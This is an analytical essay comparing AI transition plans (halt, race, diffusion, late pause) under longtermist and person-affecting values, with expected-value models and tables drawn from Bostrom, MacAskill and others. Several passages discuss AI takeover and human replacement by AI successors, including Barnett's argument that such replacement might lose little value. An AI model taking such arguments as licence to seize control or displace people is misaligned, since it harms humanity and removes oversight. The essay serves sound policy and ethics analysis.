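# Choosing an AI transition strategy under moral uncertainty

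## The planner's problem: the plans on offer and the values that divide them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would outperform people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. People hope it will cure most diseases, and perhaps ageing itself, but their fears range from permanent dictatorship to the death of everyone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked document in which Anthropic, one of the leading developers, presented prospective investors with both a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

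An AI transition strategy is a plan for reaching a world with superintelligence, or for avoiding one. Which plan looks best depends partly on facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is (here, human extinction or an equally final loss), and partly on values, such as whether people who do not yet exist count as much as people who do. A planner may have to choose while unsure about both.

The planner is an imaginary agent who looks over all the plans, picks one and sees it carried out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the abstract question of timing to turning a knob marked with dates, but adds that in reality nobody has full control of the timing and different actors want different things. A president or a laboratory's chief executive controls one part of the outcome, and a voter controls a much smaller part. Imagining a planner is still useful because it separates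 what would be worth wanting from what anyone can get. But the planner can't ignore feasibility entirely. Nobody can simply choose a worldwide halt, only try for one, so the planner has to consider what happens if the attempt only partly succeeds.

### Four plans

The halt plan is an enforced international stop to building superintelligence, lasting decades or until someone shows that it is safe. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom and argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom summarizes their proposal, nations would ban advanced AI everywhere, together with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very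 long delay.

The ban is broad because hardware and algorithms could otherwise keep improving during a halt. Bostrom points out that capability could then jump explosively when the halt ended, which would be riskier than steady progress. In the extreme case, dangerous systems would eventually run on ordinary consumer machines, and no government could police them.

One can want a halt without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* says that many problems would remain even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. These include AI-enabled coups, permanent mass unemployment, and the treatment of animals and of AI systems themselves. The essay argues that leaving these problems to an aligned superintelligence creates a dilemma. If the system's values are fixed, people must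 have settled the hard moral questions before building it. If it instead obeys its owners and lets them change its goals, the first people to control it can use it to take over the world. The essay acknowledges that a coordinated pause would be hard to get and may not be the most cost-effective thing to work on, but says it would probably be easier than solving every one of the other problems in a short time.

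A reader of the essay objected that an AI truly aligned with someone's values would deal with the whole list for that person, leaving only a struggle over whose values the AI is given. The author replied that power-hungry people would win such a struggle.

Supporters of the race plan draw the opposite lesson from the same struggle. If whoever controls the first superintelligence can shape everything afterwards, they argue, one country or coalition should build it as fast as it can to get there first. They can add that restraint may only change who wins. One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is by shifting the work towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states.

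Of the policies governments now follow, America's comes closest to a race plan. Basu writes that President Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy, and sums up the terms he offered the companies in September 2026 as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Within days, Trump also rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This falls somewhat short of the full plan, because a pure racer aims for superintelligence in the strict sense and it is hard to tell whether the administration does. Trump has ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "AI", so the phrase in an American document may refer only to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot on a government website.

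Supporters of a halt and supporters of a race both see the arrival of superintelligence as the decisive event. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be such an event. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it is transformative but nothing like a separate species. The diffusion plan builds on this view. Under it, AI spreads gradually among many people and organisations while society's defences and institutions adapt.

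Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out the plan's current form in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the November announcement of a new research organization called STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make drug testing faster. They also assume that highly capable models will stay widely available, so defences can't rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want a broad portfolio of defences with alignment as only one part, and they call resilience (roughly, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover) the most neglected of the others.

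All this depends on a forecast of whether AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves at machine speed, which might leave institutions no time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing for this possibility. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the trials with better models, which is sensible because a rejection in 2026 is weak evidence about what systems will be able to do in 2028.

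The fourth option is the late-pause plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers continue until the dangerous capability exists, then hold back deployment for safety work and testing. Bostrom argues that a month of waiting improves safety most just after the capability arrives, because safety research goes fastest then. Before that point, researchers can study only the capability's precursors. Afterward, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the rate before the capability existed, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years, whereas a halt might last decades.

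Those rates are assumptions, chosen for plausibility. The plan also depends on self-control, because it begins like the race plan but then requires the winner to stop despite having what it raced for, perhaps with a rival close behind. Bostrom notes that safety tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. He does not offer his models as a policy recommendation.

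### Where governments stand in December 2026

Actual policy doesn't match any of the four plans cleanly. The United States has opted for self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact under which they accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but legal force would have to come from future legislation, which Basu reports the text mentions only vaguely. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are first to hire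 outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

Britain wants an international agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham warns that AI may be approaching the point of improving itself with little or no human involvement, which would put the diffusion plan in trouble. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should have reason to trust that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of these guardrails requires a halt, so a government could accept all four and keep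 racing, though a supporter of the halt plan might answer that no company can honestly promise the first.

### Four questions of value

Even if the planner knew exactly what each plan would lead to, the choice could still be hard, because people disagree on certain questions of value.

On a longtermist view, effects on people in the far future dominate the choice, because those people could vastly outnumber the eight billion now alive if humanity survives. On this view, extinction would be bad mostly because all those future lives would be lost.

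On a person-affecting view, a person who never comes to exist loses nothing, and only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose matters. In his paper, Bostrom adopts a version of this view that considers only people already alive, and he leaves the standpoint that includes all possible generations for other work. His case for the late pause is therefore based only on the interests of people alive now.

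Moral views also differ on whether a planner may favour her own family, country or species. Partialist views allow or even require her to give them extra weight. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) note in *Moral Uncertainty*, the standard philosophical treatment of the subject, that if we do not know how to weigh distant strangers against compatriots, we do not know how much we owe to the global poor. Superintelligence may raise the stakes of partiality, since the citizens of the country that leads could gain more than everyone else.

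Libertarians address a different kind of question, about what anyone may do to people to achieve a good result. They hold that a better outcome does not by itself justify violating individual rights. They therefore have grounds to object both to a halt and to building superintelligence. To enforce a halt, governments would have to control what people may compute and research, and Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarian control among the dangers of a pause. A company that builds superintelligence exposes billions of people to a risk of death that they never accepted.

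One person can combine several of these answers. A father may care only about people who exist, and about his own children most of all. MacAskill and colleagues allow this, since a "theory" in their framework can be a complete moral system or a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A planner who divides 100% of her confidence among the four views has to treat them as mutually exclusive, which simplifies how most people think.

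### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

Ana and Ben agree on the facts. Building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, by which they both mean that everyone dies. A thirty-year halt would cut that to 2%. If all goes well, the new medicine soon ends nearly all deaths from disease and ageing.

Ana counts only people alive today. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to nearly 1.9 billion over thirty years, most of them already alive. Adding a 2% risk to the roughly six billion who survive the wait brings the expected deaths under the halt to about 2 billion. Building now carries a 10% risk to eight billion people, or 800 million expected deaths, so Ana wants to build. Ben also counts the generations that a catastrophe would prevent. The halt raises the chance of a human future by eight percentage points, and he would accept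 thirty years of ordinary deaths for that. Neither has made a mistake about the numbers, and further research into AI safety might not resolve their disagreement.

Dora gives future generations the same weight as Ben does, but she opposes the halt. She expects it to drive the work into covert programmes run by less careful people, so that superintelligence arrives anyway and the risk rises to 15%. She and Ben disagree about facts, so evidence is relevant to their dispute, such as evidence on how well inspectors can find a hidden data centre.

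A planner who agrees with Ana and Ben about the facts but cannot decide whose values are right is morally uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a government whose members know that a carbon tax would make present people worse off and future people better off, but do not know how to weigh these effects against each other. A planner who shares Ben's values but cannot decide between his forecast and Dora's is factually uncertain, and anyone choosing an AI strategy today is likely to be uncertain in both ways.

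The two kinds of uncertainty also interact. If Ana believed that building now carried a 40% risk, she would put the expected deaths at 3.2 billion and would want the halt, as Ben does. On her rough figures, she would switch at about 25%. Above that level, she and Ben would still disagree just as much about morality, but they would choose the same plan.

### Credence and choiceworthiness

The planner needs two quantities to reason about moral uncertainty. The first is a credence, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 100%. She can have a credence in a moral view as well as in a factual claim. For example, she might give Ben's way of counting 60% and Ana's 40%. MacAskill and colleagues do not suppose that anyone's credences are so exact, and they think their conclusions would still hold if the numbers were vague.

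An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons the view gives for choosing it. Some views only rank the options, for example with the halt first, the late pause second and the race third. Others also fix the relative size of the gaps, for example that the step from the halt down to the late pause is three times the step from the late pause to the race. Scores of 10, 7 and 6 would express this, and so would 120, 90 and 80. In general, if a set of scores *CW* represents such a view, then *k* × *CW* + *c* represents it equally well, for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, so both can be correct measures of temperature.

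This freedom causes trouble only when the planner compares scores across views, because a point on Ana's scale and a point on Ben's may differ in size. Some views may not yield numbers at all. A strict libertarian, for example, might say only that certain plans are forbidden. MacAskill and colleagues therefore hold that the right way to decide depends on how much information the views provide. When the views yield comparable numbers, their default is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the views' scores weighted by the planner's credence in each view.

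They also distinguish right options from appropriate ones. An option is right according to a moral view if no other option is more choiceworthy on that view. It is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would not prefer any other option. Suppose every view in which the planner has any credence forbids the race and permits the late pause. Racing would then be inappropriate, even if the true moral view were one she had never considered and it favoured racing.

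MacAskill and colleagues mostly assume that the facts are known, to keep things simple. A planner for the AI transition can't assume this. Even within one moral view, each plan has some probability of a good outcome and some probability of catastrophe, as in Ana's case, and the plan's choiceworthiness has to take account of both.

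## How longtermist views score the plans

Ben would accept a thirty-year halt for the sake of future generations. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the standard argument for that choice. Bostrom wrote it for utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the world as possible. He first argues for hurrying but ends up favoring caution.

### The astronomical waste argument

The first premise is that the universe has room for an enormous number of people. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

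The second premise is that these missing lives matter. Bostrom assumes that they would be worth living, that their value adds up no matter how many other happy people exist, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. At this point the argument favours speed, because bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

The third premise reverses the conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1% of even one billion years is 10 million years.

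The comparison can be written as an inequality. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, that waiting *T* years lowers it to *q*, and that each year of waiting costs a share *d* of the future's value. Waiting has the higher expected value when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *dT*) > 1 − *p*,

which is the same as

*dT* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

The left side is the share of the future that waiting costs, and the right side is the share that the extra safety gains.

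Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts *d* at only about one part in five billion per year. This is the yearly loss as the expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond our reach. In Ben's case *p* is 10%, *q* is 2% and *T* is thirty years. The left side is then 0.000000006 and the right side is about 0.08, roughly 14 million times as large. Ben should take the halt even if it lowered the risk by only one chance in a hundred million.

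A bigger future would not change this result, because both sides of the comparison are shares of the future's value. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* reaches a similar conclusion using absolute values. Speeding up progress can hardly match the value of reducing existential risk, because its value does not grow with the length of humanity's future. The exception is a future whose value grows exponentially until it ends, but such growth is unlikely to last for very long periods.

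Speeding up may not be good. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers the effect of moving all progress forward by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, say when the Sun burns out, we skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher final quality. But if progress causes the end, for example through a weapon that someone is bound to invent, the end also comes a year sooner, so we just lose a year. In that case *d* could be negative, and waiting would be a gain in itself. But the analysis covers a shift in all progress, and a halt would hold back only one technology.

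The conclusion is sensitive to the premise that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived. Bostrom says the conclusion still holds with some discounting of future goods, but on Ben's numbers it holds only if the discount is small. If well-being counted for 0.3% less each year, a thirty-year wait would cancel the benefit of the halt.

### The risks of halting

Bostrom's 10 million years accounts only for lost time. To apply the inequality to a real halt, Ben has to include in *q* every way humanity could lose its future during the halt or because of it.

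One danger is that something else destroys humanity first. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented, such as a nuclear war. (Dangers that superintelligence would not have removed threaten Ben's future under every plan, so they drop out.) Another is that the halt never ends, with probability *s*. Under a thirty-year halt, the chance of reaching a great future becomes

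0.98 × (1 − *h*)³⁰ × (1 − *s*),

and Ben should halt only if this exceeds 0.90, his chance if developers build now. With no other dangers, he can tolerate about an 8% chance that the halt becomes permanent. With no chance of permanence, he can tolerate other dangers of up to about 0.28% a year. If the halt had to last a century for the same benefit, that limit would fall below 0.09%. So a longtermist can be almost indifferent to lost time and still have good reason to want a short halt.

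*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a permanent halt would be almost as bad as extinction on a longtermist scale. It describes a humanity that gives up advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people do now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano ends it. The essay puts the value of that history at perhaps a billionth of what was possible. This estimate relies on the claim that people could hardly settle other stars without advanced AI, however long they had. The essay lists the difficulties, such as governing societies light years apart, but human science would have 100,000 years to work on them. A halt that allowed weaker AI would also leave researchers better equipped than the essay supposes.

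The chance of permanence is hard to estimate because the most ambitious proposals set no end date. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that a pause with no predictable end need not last forever, and cites the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that it might last a million years. The institutions enforcing such a pause could also become permanent.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) raises a similar worry about a moratorium on digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own. If it would be very good for such minds to exist, a temporary ban that became permanent would be a major loss. A ban might also push the work underground, where safety standards would be lower. Dora fears this, and if she is right, the inequality favours building now. Ben also has to increase *q* to account for the risk from unused hardware piling up.

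Supporters of a halt answer that waiting has the same problem in another form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt lasting decades and argues against delaying it, since nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. In the meantime, AI hardware will spread and become harder to track, and AI systems that automate AI research may find more efficient algorithms, which would make limits on hardware less effective. The paper concedes that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but says it might not be enough.

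### Whether AI successors would be worth as much

Everything so far assumes that human extinction would end nearly all value. This is plausible for an asteroid strike, but Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, denies that it holds for AI. AI systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilization and perhaps settle the galaxies that Bostrom imagined humans settling. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would kill eight billion people but would not prevent 10²³ future lives.

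If Barnett is right, the astronomical numbers no longer affect the choice, which depends instead on how many people AI might kill and how many faster medicine might save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime of diseases and ageing that AI might have cured. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further and finds that a long delay is clearly beneficial only on a view centred on the human species, a form of partiality.

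The inequality shows how much this argument needs. Let *r* be the value of an AI civilization as a share of the value of a human one. A catastrophe then costs 1 − *r* of the future, and waiting is better, to a close approximation, when

(*p* − *q*)(1 − *r*) > *dT*.

With Ben's numbers, waiting scores higher even if AI successors would be worth 99.9999% as much as we would. Barnett's argument works only if their expected value equals or exceeds ours, or if the difference fades with time.

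Barnett argues for both. Some of his critics expect AI systems to have no experiences, so a galaxy full of them would contain nothing of value. He replies that this assumes, without justification, that biological tissue has a special quality that computers can't reproduce. Uncertainty about consciousness would lower *r*, but AI minds might also be capable of better lives than ours, which would raise it. Barnett also argues that if AI systems will end up running the world anyway, a halt may only postpone that. Its supporters have to show that it would put the future on a lastingly better course, which he thinks nobody could predict.

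The best reply is that most value in a rich civilization will probably come from somebody deliberately trying to create it, so it matters what the successors want. Some people already care about creating good lives, and our descendants will inherit much of our culture and our capacity for pleasure and pain. An AI system that had seized power might care about something else entirely. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since human values drift too and AI systems learn from human writing. But people who stay in control can still decide to hand the future to AI successors if those turn out to deserve it, while humans couldn't reverse a takeover that killed them.

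Replying to Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, Charlie Guthmann pointed out that if we can't predict whether an AI civilization would make good use of the galaxies, we may not be able to predict whether a human one would either. A planner who can predict neither should doubt Bostrom's second premise as well as Barnett's conclusion. She would then have little reason to base any decision on the far future.

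### Survival may secure only a small part of the value

Guthmann's doubt raises the question of how good the future would be if humanity survived, which Bostrom's argument does not address. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) divides the expected value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

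Suppose that the chance of survival is 80% and that flourishing, the value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best feasible value. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own view. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points of survival to a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. MacAskill does not give flourishing priority, because it is less clear that anyone knows how to improve it.

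MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the 10% with cases in which one mistake ruins much of an otherwise good world, even though the people living there could be quite content. The figure may seem harsh, since most people would expect a rich and peaceful future to be nearly as good as possible. But for most of history people lived with slavery or the subjugation of women, often without seeing that anything was wrong. Future people might treat digital minds as property even though those minds can suffer. Or they might give digital minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

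The paper models the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the expected value of the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. An outcome better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. Independence is a strong assumption, because a society good at noticing its mistakes would tend to do well on all five factors.

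### Fussy and easygoing views

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. To measure closeness, they set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and "mostly great" if it is worth more. A view is fussy if mostly great futures are very unlikely (under 1%, say) even if humanity survives, unless people make a more serious effort than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

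Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, on Earth or beyond if they choose. It might score 0.8 on an easygoing view, but it scores near zero on total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being without limit. They count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A high score would also require putting the resources to almost exactly the right use, because the best uses are probably far better than ordinary good ones.

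Putting a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point more good things hardly matter, makes a view easygoing less often than one would expect. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilizations, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it, and the view behaves as though it had no ceiling. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things have separate limits, a tiny share of bad things can keep the future far from ideal. In the paper's example, one part in 10²² of our resources is enough. The view becomes easygoing only if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling, and then a slight change in the balance can move a huge civilization from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal. The paper concludes that most plausible views are fussy.

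MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a planner who is unsure which kind of view is right, so she divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. One puts no limits on value, one sets only a ceiling, and one sets both a ceiling and a floor. She has two options. The safer one offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The more ambitious one offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

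Her choice then depends on normalization, the rescaling that lets her add the views' scores together. If she sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 for every view, the safer option wins easily and the ambitious one scores far below extinction. This is because the view with an upper limit on value but no lower limit then gives the worst future a score of −10,000, and a 10% chance of that outweighs everything else. If she instead gives each view's scores the same statistical spread, the two options nearly tie. A third method matches the views in pairs, wherever they seem to agree about how much something matters, and it strongly favours the ambitious option.

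The paper draws two modest conclusions. First, the method used to compare moral views can reverse the choice of plan. Second, when all the options are better than extinction, views that set no upper limit on value should usually have the most influence, so a planner who is unsure whether to be fussy should lean towards being fussy. The second conclusion gives her a reason to care about more than survival, but the first should make her hesitate to accept extra risk for anything beyond survival.

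### How the four plans rank

To a longtermist, a plan's value is roughly the chance of survival it offers multiplied by the quality of the future that follows. Suppose the halt gives Ben a 98% chance of a future worth 10% of the best, and diffusion gives him an 85% chance of one worth 12%. Diffusion scores higher, 10.2% to 9.8%, despite the much greater risk. These figures are invented, and small changes would reverse the result. Each ranking below is likewise the most natural one under its assumptions, but doesn't strictly follow from them.

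| Longtermist variant | Plans, best first | What the order turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Survival comes first, and a halt works | Halt, late pause, diffusion, race | The halt lowers the total risk and eventually ends |
| Survival comes first, but a halt leaks or never ends | Late pause, diffusion, race, halt | The leading developer really does stop in time |
| AI successors are worth as much as humans | Race, late pause, diffusion, halt | Their expected value is no lower than ours |
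| Fussy about good futures | Diffusion, late pause, halt, race | Spreading power improves the future more than extra time does |
| Easygoing about good futures | Halt, late pause, diffusion, race | People can live very well without superintelligence, or get it safely later |

For someone like Ben, who puts survival first, the choice between a halt and a late pause depends mainly on whether researchers learn more once they have the dangerous system in front of them, and whether anyone can hold it back for the length of the pause. How long either plan lasts matters little to him. Ben counts future people, whom Bostrom's recent timing model leaves out, so he should continue a late pause as long as another month lowers the risk by more than about one in sixty billion.

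Diffusion ranks lower on these views because it relies on learning from experience. Barnett points out that aircraft, cars and anaesthesia became safer through wide use, as people found and fixed their faults. Learning this way takes time, and it works only if an accident leaves survivors. Another of his critics, who writes as titotal, observed that adapting is harder when change is very fast. So the historical record supports gradual diffusion better than it supports the acceleration Barnett wants.

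If AI successors are worth exactly as much as we are, the four plans differ by only a few billionths of the future's value. That difference is so small that, in practice, the choice would depend on the interests of people alive today.

An easygoing longtermist has the most secure reason to halt. If a common-sense utopia on Earth is already worth 0.8, even a permanent halt might lead to most of what she wants. On a fussy view, the same outcome would lose nearly all of the value.

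The fussy ranking is the least certain of the five. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* recommends halting instead, which would also give time to work on moral questions. One reader of the essay preferred to pause later, when AI could speed up that work. Another warned that AI might be superhuman at other things and still be bad at philosophy, in which case a later pause would give a fussy longtermist little help with the moral questions, where she most needs it. She might even prefer the race if she trusted one coalition's values far more than its rivals'. But MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect people with the right moral views to be more likely to win a contest of force.

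## How person-affecting views score the plans

Ana, who counts only people alive today, wanted to build superintelligence immediately. Views like hers are based on the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone (Arrhenius 2009, *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*). Supporters like it partly because it doesn't require existing people to make large sacrifices in order to create extra happy people.

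Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing applies this idea to superintelligence. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery may kill her, but the disease will if she goes untreated, and a better surgeon may become available if she can wait. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because that player is healthy and risks death for nothing.

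### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the planner either launches superintelligence today or never does. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

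(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

The general version allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a success, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀).

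The limit rises to 98.6% if life after a success is twice as good as it is now, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

Almost all of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that superintelligence cures ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

### Choosing a date

A real planner can also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀ × exp(−*rt*). (If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105.) The expected remaining years of life are then

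*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ × exp(−*rt*)] / *m*₁.

The first term covers the years that people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

*c* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

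The table gives this critical risk for several rates of safety progress, with the best waiting times for different levels of risk today.

| Share of risk removed each year | Critical risk | Wait if risk is 5% now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
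| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(A reader who rebuilt the model found a misprint in Bostrom's own table, which has 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4.)

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the planner waits until the risk is very low, which takes only a year or two. When progress is slow, another year of waiting reduces the risk so little that she should launch immediately at most levels of risk. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. In this version of the model, never launching is best only if the risk exceeds 97% and nobody can reduce it.

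The model overstates the harm of waiting. To get 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million out of eight billion. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Death rates stay low for most of life and then climb steeply, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than under a constant 2.5% rate. This greatly changes some cells of the table. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.8% into the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to nearly eleven years. The true best wait would be slightly shorter, because today's population would age during it.

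Ana's thirty-year halt shows the same effect. In Bostrom's model, more than half of all people die during those thirty years, so she should build now unless the risk is above 52%. If 1.9 billion people die instead, as she assumed, the break-even risk is about 23%, close to the 25% she got by simply counting deaths.

### Impatience, quality and caution

People may not value the year 3000 as much as next year, and may not want to gamble the life they have for a much longer one. Bostrom adds such attitudes one at a time, so each row of the next table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column gives the risk above which the planner should never launch if safety research makes no progress.

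| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | Never launch above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 97% |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 44% |
| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 72% |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

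At a 3% annual discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years at full value, and the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. Discounting therefore leaves the planner with much less to gain from a launch and nearly as much to lose. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, her best option is to wait 612 years. Nobody alive today could expect to live that long, so for them the wait is effectively a permanent halt.

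A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, a planner who discounts at 3% and faces a risk that falls by 10% a year should wait while the risk is above 34%, because waiting makes her more likely to reach the good life. Once life after the launch is sufficiently better, a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon. If life becomes twice as good and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

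To model caution, Bostrom assumes that each additional year adds less value than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His formula makes the value of a life proportional to its length (after discounting and adjusting for quality) raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling her remaining life. Many people are surely more cautious than that. In the second case in the table, a planner with these preferences launches while the risk is still about 21%.

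### Why the pause should come late

So far we have assumed that safety research progresses at a steady rate, but the case for the late-pause plan depends on that rate changing. Bostrom assumes that once researchers have the dangerous system to work with, they remove risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

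Suppose the capability is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year, both until the capability arrives and during the five slower years. The best pause after it arrives is then 3.6 months if the risk today is 5%, nine months if it is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. These figures account for the 3% discount, the better quality of life and the aversion to risk.

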